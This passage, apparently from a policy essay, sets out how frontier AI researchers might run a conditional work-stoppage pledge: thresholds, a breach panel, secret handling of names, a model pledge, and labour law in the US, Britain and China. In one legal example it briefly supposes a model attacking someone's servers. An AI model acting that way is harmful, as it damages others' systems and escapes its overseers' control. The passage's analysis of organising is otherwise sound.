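### Who may sign and what they promise

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a walkout pledge in May 2026. If at least N employees at each frontier company sign, each signatory will "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months. The proposal leaves N and K open and asks researchers which version they could accept.

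A pledge to withhold work should count only people who build, train or test models, because "employees" is too broad a category. The copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list that akrolsmir posted includes recruiters, an account executive and a content producer. Their support is worth having, but withholding their work wouldn't delay a model. People in other roles could sign a separate statement of support.

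The organisers should define this group before anyone signs. Cashman points out that if the person holding the names has to judge each newcomer, a rejection could reveal something about who has already joined.

Stopping all capability research for months is a lot to promise, and a group that wants one company to meet one condition can ask for less. Signatories could pause work on the model concerned and its successor, carry on with the rest of their jobs, and resume the paused work once the company complies. More people would keep this narrower pledge, and managers would find it harder to describe it as abandoning the job.

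### One threshold or several

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* lists seven companies, including two in China, and requires N signatures at each, because few people want to stop while their rivals carry on. But under this rule, the pledge fails if any one company falls short. If each company had an even chance of reaching N, independently of the others, all seven would reach it less than 1% of the time. Managers who wanted to prevent the stoppage would only have to discourage signing at one company. The proposal acknowledges that researchers in China may face government scrutiny as well as dismissal, and leaves open whether a version without them would be worthwhile.

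A single total for the whole industry removes the veto, but it lets one company supply most of the names. The choice matters because the number of signers can vary widely between companies. On its first day, *Pacing the Frontier* had 533 signers at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at all other employers combined, by akrolsmir's count.

| Rule | Result with those signatures | Weakness |
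|---|---|---|
| 50 at each of the seven companies | Fails | Any one company can block it |
| 1,000 in total | Passes | Nearly half the people stopping would be at Anthropic |
| 50 at any three companies, binding only staff at companies that reach 50 | Passes, binding staff at four companies | The other three keep working |

A pledge to stop work would get fewer names, but the third rule is the best of the three. If each company again has an even chance of reaching 50, at least three would reach it about 77% of the time. The chances aren't actually independent, because an accident that alarmed researchers at OpenAI would alarm researchers at Google too. That dependence makes the gap between the rules smaller but doesn't remove the veto.

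If the condition concerns one company's own conduct, such as a skipped test, staff there can act without waiting for a threshold of signers at other companies. The delay they are asking for is short enough that rivals would gain little from it.

A designer can set the signature threshold at one company by working backwards from how many people have to act. Stopping work on a named model is harder than declining one task and easier than stopping all capability research, so perhaps 40% of signatories would do it. If forty people stopping would be enough to hurt the company, the group needs 100 signatures. Some signers may also be acting in bad faith, and Cashman warns that they could disown the statement as soon as it appeared. If, pessimistically, one signer in six is acting in bad faith, the threshold rises to 120.

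The pledge could let each signer choose the smallest group they are willing to be named in. Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, designed a system for reporting wrongdoing that works this way. If three people report the same offender and want groups of at least two, three and five, the system reveals nobody, because no group among them meets every member's minimum. If a fourth person then reports the offender and wants a group of at least three, the system reveals the three people whose minimums are two, three and three, and keeps the remaining name sealed. Arun, Kate and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer might want a minimum of 50, or even 5,000.

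Suppose 150 people sign a pledge, and each names the smallest group they are willing to be part of. Sixty want at least 50 people, 50 want at least 100, and 40 want at least 200. The holder sets aside the 40, and the pledge binds the other 110, whose minimums are all met. This lets cautious people sign without blocking the rest. It is harder to explain than a single minimum for everyone, which a first attempt should probably use.

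Paying people to sign suits fundraising better than a pledge to stop work. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed a way of raising money in which contributors receive a payment if the threshold isn't reached, so anyone who wants the project to happen gains either way. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports that such bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments. But a fund can collect contributions automatically, whereas nobody can force signatories to stop work. A bonus would attract people who wanted the payment but didn't intend to stop work, and the bank transfers would leave a record of who had signed.

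### Deciding whether the trigger has occurred

A launch before the outside tester has published its two answers is a good trigger because it takes little judgement to recognise. Somebody will still have to rule on odd cases, such as whether giving a model to a subsidiary's staff counts as a launch.

The members could vote on whether the company has breached its commitments, but finding a breach would put their own jobs at risk, so they might find reasons not to see one. A single outside adjudicator would not have that stake in the answer, but the company would need to win over, hire or sue only one person to influence the decision.

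A panel of three is harder to capture. One member might be a retired judge, another an experienced labour arbitrator, and the third an engineer who knows how companies train models and no longer works for one. None should take money from a frontier company while serving or for two years afterwards. The ban on later jobs probably matters more than the ban on current income, because a company can hint at a well-paid post without putting an offer in writing. Many people with the right knowledge will turn the role down because of these bans, so the organisers should find the panel before they collect signatures.

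The panel should decide only what the company did, not how dangerous the model is. Otherwise people who agreed on a ten-day test would end up arguing about human extinction. Management should have a couple of days to reply before the panel rules, because a mistaken finding of breach would put a hundred jobs at risk. If the company won't supply a fact the panel needs, the panel should assume the fact counts against the company. Without that rule, the company's easiest way to avoid a trigger would be to stop answering questions.

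### Keeping the names secret

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes collecting signatories' real names and proof of where they work, but acknowledges that every way of checking a work email address carries some risk. A confirmation message, for example, passes through the employer's servers. The February 2026 letter from Google and OpenAI staff against the Pentagon's demands shows that checks are possible on a large scale. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, its first 450 or so signers were all verified as current employees, although about half stayed anonymous in public.

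A pledge to stop work calls for more careful verification. Each person could use their own phone to show a lawyer a recent payslip on a video call. At ten minutes per call, checking 120 people would take twenty hours.

Timing can also expose people. If a researcher registers the day after an argument about a skipped test, anyone who learns the date can guess why. Arun and colleagues recommend that people register long before they have anything to report, and that the system generate dummy entries at random times. A group could do something similar by verifying staff for an annual safety survey and inviting them to sign the pledge months later.

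The best working model is Callisto, an American non-profit organisation for survivors of sexual assault at universities. A survivor records what happened and who did it, and the system encrypts the record. Nobody can open it unless a second person names the same attacker. An outside lawyer then contacts each survivor separately, and they decide whether to meet or take any action.

Universities originally hosted Callisto's system, and early users were six times more likely to report an assault. But universities cared more about their reputations than about survivors, according to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026), and in October 2023 Callisto opened its current service directly to anyone with an American university email address. A pledge site that a frontier company hosted or paid for would have the same conflict of interest.

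Callisto's own staff have no key to the records, because a court could order the organisation to hand over anything its employees can decrypt (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, *Callisto*, 2018). Only the outside lawyers can open a matched record, and it is protected from disclosure because they receive it in order to give legal advice. A list of signatories that a lawyer merely stored might not have that protection, so it would be safest for the lawyer to advise each signatory on the risks as well.

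The encryption treats the secret key as the height at which a sloping line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. One point on the line reveals nothing about the key, because infinitely many lines pass through it, but two points fix the line and therefore the key. Rajan and colleagues use this so that two matching reports can unlock each other. For a pledge, three holders could each keep a different point, and any two of them could open the list. The holders should be hard to pressure at the same time, for instance a law firm, a university department and a trade union in different countries.

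A group of 120 could also give the list to one lawyer they all know, and some members would trust the lawyer more than mathematics they can't check. Splitting the key is worth the trouble mainly when members work at several companies and don't know the same people.

People also try to trick such systems. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that attackers often enter their own details into Callisto, so the lawyer checks every report before putting anyone in touch. A manager could likewise ask a few loyal employees to sign, to learn how the pledge is going or to push the count past the threshold while the real group is still too small. The holders should check the whole list again before releasing it. The pledge itself could also be a fake set up to collect names, so a researcher should phone the holders before signing, using a number she found herself.

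The May 2026 proposal would publish a running count of signatories at each company, under labels such as "Org A". This would help signatories to prepare, and the rising count helped OpenAI's staff in 2023. But managers could probably guess which company was which, and a jump after a team meeting would suggest that people on that team had signed. If the count stuck at 27, managers would also know they had little to fear. It would be safer to tell only the signatories, once a month, how many dozens of people have signed.

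The group also has to decide when to reveal the signers' names. In the May 2026 proposal, reaching the threshold both reveals the names and starts the stoppage. When a pledge also depends on a condition, years may pass between reaching the threshold and stopping work. If the group reveals the names at the threshold, managers can use that time to offer bonuses to the most valuable members or move them to other projects. If it waits until the condition is met, a hundred people who have never discussed the stoppage must stop work together within days. Revealing the names at the threshold seems better, because people who know who else is relying on them are more likely to act. Managers also have more reason to believe a list of names than an anonymous count.

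### Leaving the pledge and ending the action

Before the names are published, anyone should be able to withdraw privately without giving a reason. Callisto lets people change or delete their records in the same way. Once the names are public, signers should give a month's notice, which is fairer to the others. Nobody should be able to withdraw between a reported breach and the end of the stoppage, except for illness or serious hardship. A pledge should lapse when its signer leaves the company, as the May 2026 proposal suggests.

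The stoppage should end as soon as the company complies, but it also needs a time limit, because few people will sign up to lose their pay indefinitely. The limit can't be too short. Suppose the signatories are a fifth of the company's researchers and 40% of them keep their word. On the earlier model, with a = 0.4, a six-week stoppage would delay the company's progress by about a day and a half. An outside test would take two or three days, so management would do better to wait out the stoppage. A three-month stoppage would cause a delay of about three days, which is roughly enough to make complying the better choice. The delay would be longer if the people who stopped were hard to replace.

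### How a pledge fails

Most failures give some warning.

| Failure | Early sign | What the group can do |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge never reaches its threshold | Signatures dry up after the first few weeks | Destroy the names at the deadline and try a smaller promise |
| Members dispute the trigger | They disagree about invented test cases | Rewrite the condition before anyone signs |
| The employer keeps only to the letter | Products get new labels such as "preview" | Tighten the wording at the next renewal |
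| The company captures the adjudicator | Rulings arrive late, or a panel member starts consulting for the industry | Replace that member, but never during a dispute |
| Someone leaks the names | Managers approach several signatories in the same week | Warn everyone within a day and let each person choose to withdraw or go public |

The organisers can find many ambiguities in the condition with a simple test. They can write ten short cases, such as a model given to forty customers as a trial, and ask twenty colleagues separately whether each one is a breach. If five of them disagree with the rest about a case, a hundred signatories would argue about it with their jobs at stake.

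If a company follows the pledge's wording but defeats its purpose, members will feel cheated and want to stop work. They would do better to keep working and fix the text at the next renewal. If they stop work when the company has technically complied, management learns that complying gains it nothing.

According to the May 2026 proposal, even a pledge that attracts too few names would have some value, because the failure would be evidence that researchers won't restrain their own industry, which strengthens the case for government action. This is true, but managers would learn the same thing, and the next organisers would start from a weaker position. This is another reason to keep an unsuccessful count private.

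### A model pledge

The text below is for staff at one company and uses the outside test as its condition. The annexes would contain the detailed wording of the test, the list of testers, and the names of the holders and the panel. A lawyer should check all of it before anyone signs.

> **Pledge by research staff at [company]**
>
> **1. Who may sign.** You may sign if [company] employs you to build, train or test AI models and you have shown the holders proof of this.
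>
> **2. Our condition.** Before [company] gives a model to any of the users in Annex A, a tester from Annex B must have the access set out there and must publish its two answers.
>
> **3. Our promise.** If [company] breaks this condition, each of us will stop work on that model and its successor on the Monday after the panel's ruling. We will keep doing the rest of our jobs. Signatories whose visas depend on [company] may instead promise only to decline new tasks on that model.
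>
> **4. Threshold.** This pledge binds nobody until 120 people have signed and the holders have published their names. If we don't reach 120 by [date], the holders will destroy the list and announce nothing.
>
> **5. Names.** Three holders keep the list encrypted, and it takes two of them to open it. At 120 signatures they will check every name and give each of us three days to withdraw in private. If at least 120 of us remain, they will publish all the names at once.
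>
> **6. Rulings.** Any signatory may report a breach to the panel. [Company] has two working days to reply, and the panel has five to publish a majority decision with reasons. The panel decides only whether [company] met the condition. If [company] withholds a fact, the panel will assume that the fact counts against [company]. If the panel misses its deadline, we will decide by a two-thirds vote.
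>
> **7. Leaving.** After publication, you may withdraw with thirty days' notice, but not between a reported breach and the end of a stoppage, except for illness or serious hardship. Your pledge ends if you leave [company]. If fewer than 100 of us remain, nobody is bound until the number recovers. The pledge expires after a year for anyone who doesn't renew it.
>
> **8. Going back.** We will return together when the tester has published its answers or after three months, whichever comes first. If [company] dismisses anyone for keeping this pledge, the rest of us will stay out until it takes them back, but no longer than the same three months.
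>
> **9. Limits.** We will add no joint demands for one year. Nothing here obliges any of us to keep working on something we think is wrong.

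## What the law allows

In the United States, the third clause of the model pledge is probably the most open to legal challenge. It has signatories stop work on one model and keep doing the rest of their jobs, and US law protects people who walk out together much better than people who stay on the job but refuse some tasks. In Britain, the safety condition itself is probably the bigger problem, because a lawful strike there has to be mainly about employment. This is general information, not legal advice, and much of it is guesswork, since no court seems to have ruled on a joint refusal to build AI.

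### Is public safety a working condition?

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids dismissing employees for concerted activity, which means acting together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In January 1959 seven workers at a Baltimore machine shop went home together because the heating had failed on a bitterly cold day, and the company fired them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that the firings were illegal, even though the seven had no union and had made no formal demand before leaving.

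The outcome was different in a 2004 case, in which two nursing home employees had called a state hotline because the building was too hot. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, decided the Act didn't protect them, because they had called about the residents' welfare and not their own working conditions.

A demand for outside testing before a model's release looks more like the hot nursing home case than the cold machine shop case. Researchers could argue that a model dangerous to everyone is dangerous to them too. Under one clause of the Act, leaving work over "abnormally dangerous conditions" doesn't count as a strike. But the clause concerns danger at the place of work, and the Supreme Court has asked for objective evidence of that danger.

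The conditions discussed earlier differ a lot in how closely they relate to the signatories' own jobs. These ratings are guesses.

| Condition | Link to working conditions |
|---|---|
| Right to decline a task | Strong |
| Removal of gag clauses | Strong |
| Protection from retaliation | Strong |
| Safety case before staff use a new model | Arguable, since the model may have access to staff messages and work alongside them |
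| Notice before a safety framework changes | Weak, unless the framework includes protections for staff |
| Outside test before release | Weak |

The 2026 outline for a resignation agreement is pessimistic about unions under American law. It notes that employers must bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment but not over business strategy, and that the law excludes supervisors and lets employers permanently replace many strikers. Matt Bruenig, an American labour lawyer, disagreed with much of this in a detailed public reply, which persuaded the outline's writer that a union was more feasible than it had seemed.

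The pessimistic reading is right about bargaining. An American company also generally has to bargain only with its own staff, which is a serious obstacle to a legally recognised union across the industry. But an informal union has no bargaining rights anyway. Its members mainly need protection from dismissal, which covers more subjects than the duty to bargain does. In 1978 the Supreme Court protected employees who handed out a union newsletter criticising a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage, though their employer had no control over the veto. The Court also warned that the connection to employees' interests can become too remote for the law to protect them. A pledge that mentions only the public would risk losing protection for this reason, so American signatories should include at least one sincere demand about their own jobs.

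Researchers should also be careful about how they criticise their employer in public. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed a television station to dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a labour dispute with the station, but the leaflets didn't mention it. A researcher who tells reporters that her employer's model is dangerous should therefore say in the same statement what she and her colleagues are asking for as employees.

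### Walking out or refusing one task

American law generally doesn't protect a partial strike, in which employees stay at work and collect their pay but refuse some of their duties. The reasoning is that employees may withhold their labour but may not set their own terms while being paid. The same rule applies to deliberate slowdowns and, usually, to a series of short stoppages. The NLRB has sometimes protected a single brief refusal, such as refusing one evening of overtime, but refusing to work on one model for three months is very different.

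This is awkward for anyone designing a pledge, because people are most likely to keep a promise to decline a named task. The nine Google engineers who wouldn't build the air gap in 2018 seem to have relied more on their managers' patience than on the law. The "research strikes" that DeepMind staff have discussed would have even less protection in the US, because they are deliberate slowdowns.

A group at an American company could avoid the problem in two ways. It could first win a contractual right to decline tasks, so that refusing one would no longer breach anyone's duties. Or it could rewrite the third clause so that signatories stop all work, without pay, until the company complies. Fewer people would sign that, and the group would probably have to shorten a three-month limit to a few weeks.

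Strikers can be replaced even in a full walkout. In NLRB v. Mackay Radio (1938), the Supreme Court said an employer may hire permanent replacements for people striking over economic demands. The strikers are not dismissed, and they have first claim on suitable vacancies, but none may open for years. The risk is much greater for a recent recruit than for someone whose skills the company can't find elsewhere.

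OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation* explains, however, that an employer may never permanently replace, with people or technology, employees who strike over its violation of the Act, such as an illegal dismissal. A strike over the dismissal of one signatory could therefore have stronger legal protection than the original refusal. The article argues that the law should also treat some automation of ordinary strikers' jobs as illegal retaliation. AI companies are unusually well placed to attempt such automation.

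The law also forbids employers to punish workers because they seem likely to strike. The NLRB cites a 1989 case in which a company picked likely strikers for layoffs, and another in which an employer isolated a worker partly because of strikes it thought he might join. People on a published list of signatories are likely strikers, so managers who used the list to choose whom to lay off would be taking a legal risk. But the protection depends on the kind of strike the signatories have promised, and it may not cover a partial strike.

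### Team leaders

The Act excludes supervisors and managers, so a company can dismiss them for joining a walkout. Someone is a supervisor, whatever their job title, if they have authority to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to recommend such things effectively, and use independent judgment in doing so. The employer has to prove that someone is a supervisor.

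A researcher who decides which experiments a project runs, but has no say over anyone's pay or job, may well be an ordinary employee. One who writes performance reviews that determine bonuses is probably a supervisor. A very senior scientist with no staff could still fall outside the Act as a manager if she makes company policy.

This weakens the group's bargaining power, because many of the people who are hardest to replace also lead teams. Team leads can still sign a statement of support or resign. It is less clear that they should recruit for the pledge, since a junior colleague may feel unable to refuse.

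### The labour board in late 2026

Employees who think their employer has broken the Act must file a charge with the NLRB within six months; they can't simply sue. For an illegal firing, the board usually orders the employer to take the person back and make up lost pay, minus what he or she earned elsewhere. An AI researcher who finds another well-paid job within a month might therefore win the case but get little money, though a claim for lost shares could be worth more.

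The board is slow and has become less friendly to employees. It couldn't decide cases for nearly a year after President Trump dismissed one of its members in 2025 (Wiessner, 2026, *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*). In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican, giving the party the three votes that the board by tradition needs to overrule its precedents. Companies including Amazon and SpaceX are also arguing in court that the board's procedures violate the Constitution.

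On 23 September the board's new majority returned to a rule that makes it easier for employers to punish misconduct during protected activity, according to Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct*. An employer can now usually defend a dismissal by showing that it would have dismissed the person for the misconduct anyway. A company could make this argument against a signatory who swears at a director or copies a confidential file during a walkout. In August the board's general counsel, who acts as its chief prosecutor, published a list of 13 precedents she wanted the board to reconsider, according to Law360's *NLRB Top Cop Announces 13 Precedents She Hopes To Shift*.

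Some of the rulings most useful to an informal union are recent. In 2023 the board broadened its test of what counts as concerted activity, reversing a 2019 decision, according to OnLabor (2023). Perkins Coie's *Labor Law Today* (2024) lists another 2023 ruling, which protects employees who speak up for people who aren't employees. That case concerned a would-be colleague, so extending the protection to employees who speak up for the general public would be a big step even for a sympathetic board.

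Residential assistants at Stanford, students paid to look after other students, won a ruling in September that 436 of them were employees with the right to hold a union vote, but they withdrew their petition on the eve of the vote. According to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*, they feared the National Labor Relations Board would use their case to take the same rights away from student workers everywhere, including many doctoral researchers. An informal union has similar reasons to avoid becoming the test case on whether AI safety is a working condition, so it should plan as if the law will help it late or not at all.

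### Strikes and recognition in Britain

British law separates recognition from the right to strike. The DeepMind unions have asked the Central Arbitration Committee for a ballot on recognition, which would cover about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny. A majority of those voting would be enough to win it, Steinhorn reports. But Google is broadly correct that recognition would have narrow effects. When the committee imposes recognition, the law requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Bargaining over anything else requires the employer's agreement.

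In Britain, a union can call a strike even if the employer doesn't recognise it. It has to ballot the members it wants to strike, give the employer notice, and have a "trade dispute" with that employer. If it does, the employer can't fairly dismiss people for taking part. The Employment Rights Act 2025 extended this protection beyond the previous twelve weeks and shortened the notice period to ten days. People who stop work without a union and a ballot have much less protection, so an informal union could protect its members better by having them join an existing union that is willing to hold the ballot.

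The trade dispute is the difficult part, because it has to relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals, discipline or how work is divided between employees. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was a political matter and not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union could have asked for a new contract term under which its members didn't have to work on broadcasts to South Africa. A dispute over that term might have been lawful.

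DeepMind staff are asking for a term very close to Denning's clause. A demand that nobody should have to work on a model released without an outside test would take the same form and have much the same practical effect as demanding the test. But in 1982 the House of Lords warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment merely by insisting on a contract term, and Parliament tightened the definition of a trade dispute the same year. A court would probably look at what the organisers had said over the previous six months, and a late clause about job duties wouldn't convince it if their leaflets had all been about human extinction.

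Refusing one task is easier in Britain than in the US, because a British union can ballot for action short of a strike. But workers who refuse can still lose all their pay. In the 1980s, a London housing officer joined a boycott of enquiries from councillors but did the rest of his job for about five weeks. The council had warned that it wouldn't accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal held that it owed him no pay for those weeks.

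British law also protects some individuals who refuse to endanger others. In the 1990s, a chef claimed that his employer had dismissed him for refusing to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal ruled that the protection can cover dangers to the public as well as to colleagues. The employee must reasonably believe that the danger is serious and imminent. This could protect an engineer who refuses to switch off the monitoring on a model that is already attacking somebody's servers, but it would be hard to apply to a model that might be dangerous next year.

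### What staff in China could do

Chinese law doesn't make striking a crime in itself, but it gives strikers no right to keep their jobs. The only legal unions belong to a federation under the Communist Party's control, and the authorities have detained people who organised outside it. An employee can refuse an order that puts their own safety at risk. They can also normally resign with 30 days' notice, though their contract may then restrict them from working for competitors.

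Chinese programmers ran a large online campaign against long working hours in 2019, mostly under pseudonyms and without a strike. Staff at Alibaba or DeepSeek could similarly publish technical warnings, raise problems internally or choose other projects. Nobody abroad should press them to put their names on a pledge.

### When a joint refusal becomes an illegal boycott

Competition law normally forbids people who sell the same thing from agreeing not to sell it. Employees in the US are exempt, because Congress decided in 1914 that human labour "is not a commodity" and later stopped courts from blocking most strikes. Self-employed people may not be exempt.

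The leading case concerns about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people in criminal cases and were paid $30 an hour for time in court. In 1983 they jointly refused new cases until the city raised the rate, which it did within about two weeks. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), the Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott. The lawyers argued that better pay would give their clients a better defence and that the boycott was political speech. The Court rejected both arguments, mainly because the lawyers were seeking more money for themselves.

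Researchers who ask for a safety test and no money are in a better legal position. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a boycott for racial equality that targeted white-owned shops in Mississippi. But good motives don't always help. In 1978 the Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members, and refused to consider the argument that price competition would make buildings less safe.

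An academic who declines an unpaid collaboration with an AI company, as the KAIST boycotters did with a university, probably faces little legal risk. The risk is higher for a group of consultants who sell their services to several companies and all refuse at once, though the law here isn't settled. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that self-employed jockeys in Puerto Rico could jointly refuse to race in order to get higher pay, because the dispute was about their labour. A cautious organiser would keep contractors out of the pledge until a competition lawyer has reviewed it.

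Employers should stay out of the pledge too. Workers can lose the exemption when they combine with businesses, so if a chief executive helps to write a pledge covering several companies, it could look like an agreement between competitors rather than a labour agreement. Open letters to a government raise this problem much less, which is one reason managers could sign *Pacing the Frontier*.

A pledge across companies also has to avoid the American ban on secondary boycotts, in which a union puts pressure on one business to influence another. In 1980 dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court later held that this was an illegal secondary boycott, because it hurt companies that had no part in the dockworkers' dispute with the Soviet Union. If a pledge had OpenAI's staff stop work because Google skipped a test, OpenAI could make a similar complaint.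 Each signatory's promise should therefore depend on what her own employer does.

### Secrets and whistleblowing

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something. They do much less for people who refuse to work, and they usually protect a report only if it goes to the right recipient.

California's SB 53 protects frontier company employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most capability researchers don't have a job that qualifies, and the law doesn't mention outside testers or journalists.

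An older California law may be more useful to them. It forbids punishing nearly all employees for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a statute or regulation. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. So if a company's framework commits it to running a certain test before release, an engineer who refuses to ship the model without that test is arguably refusing to help break the law, though a court might disagree. She could refuse alone, and the test wouldn't have to be a working condition, but she would need a real violation or good grounds to believe there was one.

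This complicates the earlier advice to set conditions that go beyond the law. Those conditions add more than ones the law already covers, but people who refuse work over them get less protection. A group could use both kinds and ask its most exposed members to act only on breaches of the published framework.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover more people. It would protect AI company employees and contractors who report serious dangers to regulators, to Congress or internally, even if no law has been broken. The bill had apparently not passed by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January.

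British law already protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a danger to health or safety in the public interest. It voids any contract term that would prevent such a report, including the relevant part of a lifelong gag clause. Telling the employer or a regulator is fairly safe, but the conditions for protection are much stricter for workers who go to the press.

### The OpenAI dismissals

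A dispute about safety can quickly become one about confidentiality. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) added that some material had reportedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

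The three denied wrongdoing a week later in a letter to the company's safety bodies. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

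OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what the three researchers had shared. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three also wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before.

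Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A legal claim would depend on what the documents contained, what the three researchers had permission to share, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar sharing by others. SB 53 might not support a claim, because METR isn't on its list of recipients. The National Labor Relations Act's protection for concerted activity might not apply either, since the researchers' public complaints are mostly about safety work, not their terms of employment.

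Members of an informal union would talk to outside testers, staff at rival companies and a panel that wants facts, which looks a lot like what OpenAI punished. Even an innocent message could give a company grounds to dismiss the organiser, and colleagues might not know whether to believe the official reason. The group can lower this risk by choosing triggers that members can prove from public information, such as a missing page on a tester's website. Members shouldn't send company documents to the panel or to each other. Anyone who thinks a document has to be disclosed should consult her own lawyer first. US trade secret law protects people who give secrets to a lawyer or an official in confidence, if they do it solely to report a suspected violation of law.

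### Three people considering the same pledge

Suppose three people at one company are thinking of signing. The first is a research engineer in California who manages nobody and is an American citizen. The second leads a team there, writes its performance reviews and is on an H-1B visa. The third is a researcher in London and a British citizen.

| | Engineer in California | Team leader in California | Researcher in London |
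|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a full walkout | Protected if the demands are close enough to working conditions | Probably unprotected, as a supervisor | Protected after an official ballot in a genuine trade dispute |
| Declining one task with colleagues | Usually unprotected | Unprotected | Protected after a ballot, but may lose all pay |
| Refusing to help break the law | Protected by California law | Protected by California law | Some protection, strongest if danger is imminent |
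| Main danger | Permanent replacement, or a ruling that public safety doesn't count | Dismissal, then about 60 days to find a new sponsor | An injunction against the strike |
| Sensible promise | A short, complete walkout | Refuse only work that would breach the published safety framework | Join a union and vote for action in a ballot |

The London researcher has the strongest formal protection, but a judge can stop a strike before it starts if the union ran the ballot incorrectly or the dispute doesn't legally qualify. The engineer can act faster because American law doesn't require a ballot, but he may wait two years to find out whether he was entitled to act. The team leader has the least protection of the three, despite having the most influence over the model.

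Researchers can't all safely make the same promise. They could still share a condition, a panel and a threshold, with a separate promise for each in an annex. Although the team leader's promise looks small, a project may be harder to run when its leaders won't sign off an untested release than when it is short a few staff.

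## Refusing from inside, resigning or staying

A researcher who could safely sign a pledge may still think signing is the wrong choice. Some of her friends would tell her to resign now and say why in public. Others would tell her to stay at the most careful company she can find and help it keep its lead. Both sides argued at length in the autumn of 2026, mostly about what companies should do, and both will object to an informal union.

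### The argument over stopping alone

Scott Alexander's post *Against SURA* argues against "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the idea that anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone must stop building it at once, whatever everyone else does. Under the definition that Mowshowitz quotes, companies and countries must stop too, and employees should quit even if they work on safety and believe their company is better than its rivals.

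Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees to. His second is a pause among the companies that take the danger most seriously. He doubts that a global pause will happen, so he wants those companies to be well placed without one. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes this fallback, "Plan C". Under this plan, the careful companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously capable, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe, then release it just before less careful companies catch up. The plan needs careful people inside those companies, which is why Alexander doesn't want them to resign.

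Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that any company could reason that powerful AI is dangerous, that its own people are the good ones, and that it should therefore build the AI first. He would rather people followed rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them.

Alexander replied that he favours bargaining, but that when bargaining fails, the better side shouldn't surrender. He thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that had stopped the cartels would be very unlikely to reward the citizens.

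Much of this disagreement is about how much it matters which company builds superintelligence first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company has a 60% chance of being first and a careless one has 40%. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company wins and 40% if the careless one does, or 28% overall. If a wave of resignations cuts the careful company's chance of winning to 50%, the overall risk rises to 30%. If a global pause would lower the risk to 5%, the resignations have to create an 8% chance of a pause to offset that increase. But if the careful company's risk is 35%, close to its rival's 40%, a chance of about 1.5% is enough. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligence therefore has a much stronger reason to leave than someone who trusts her own company to manage it.

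Mowshowitz concedes that a global pause probably won't happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that extreme forms of unilateral stopping could hurt Plan C, but he expects reasonable forms to help even there.

Plan C also requires the careful companies to have enough of a lead to slow down. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks that Anthropic's lead will probably end up being less than a month. If it is a month, a three-day wait for an outside test would use up a tenth of it, which a supporter of Plan C could probably accept. A stoppage that set Anthropic back by sixteen days would use up more than half, so a supporter should sign only if she expects the threat to work without a long stoppage. Alexander himself wants staff to organise, so he isn't against refusing in principle.

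### A pause that ends if nobody follows

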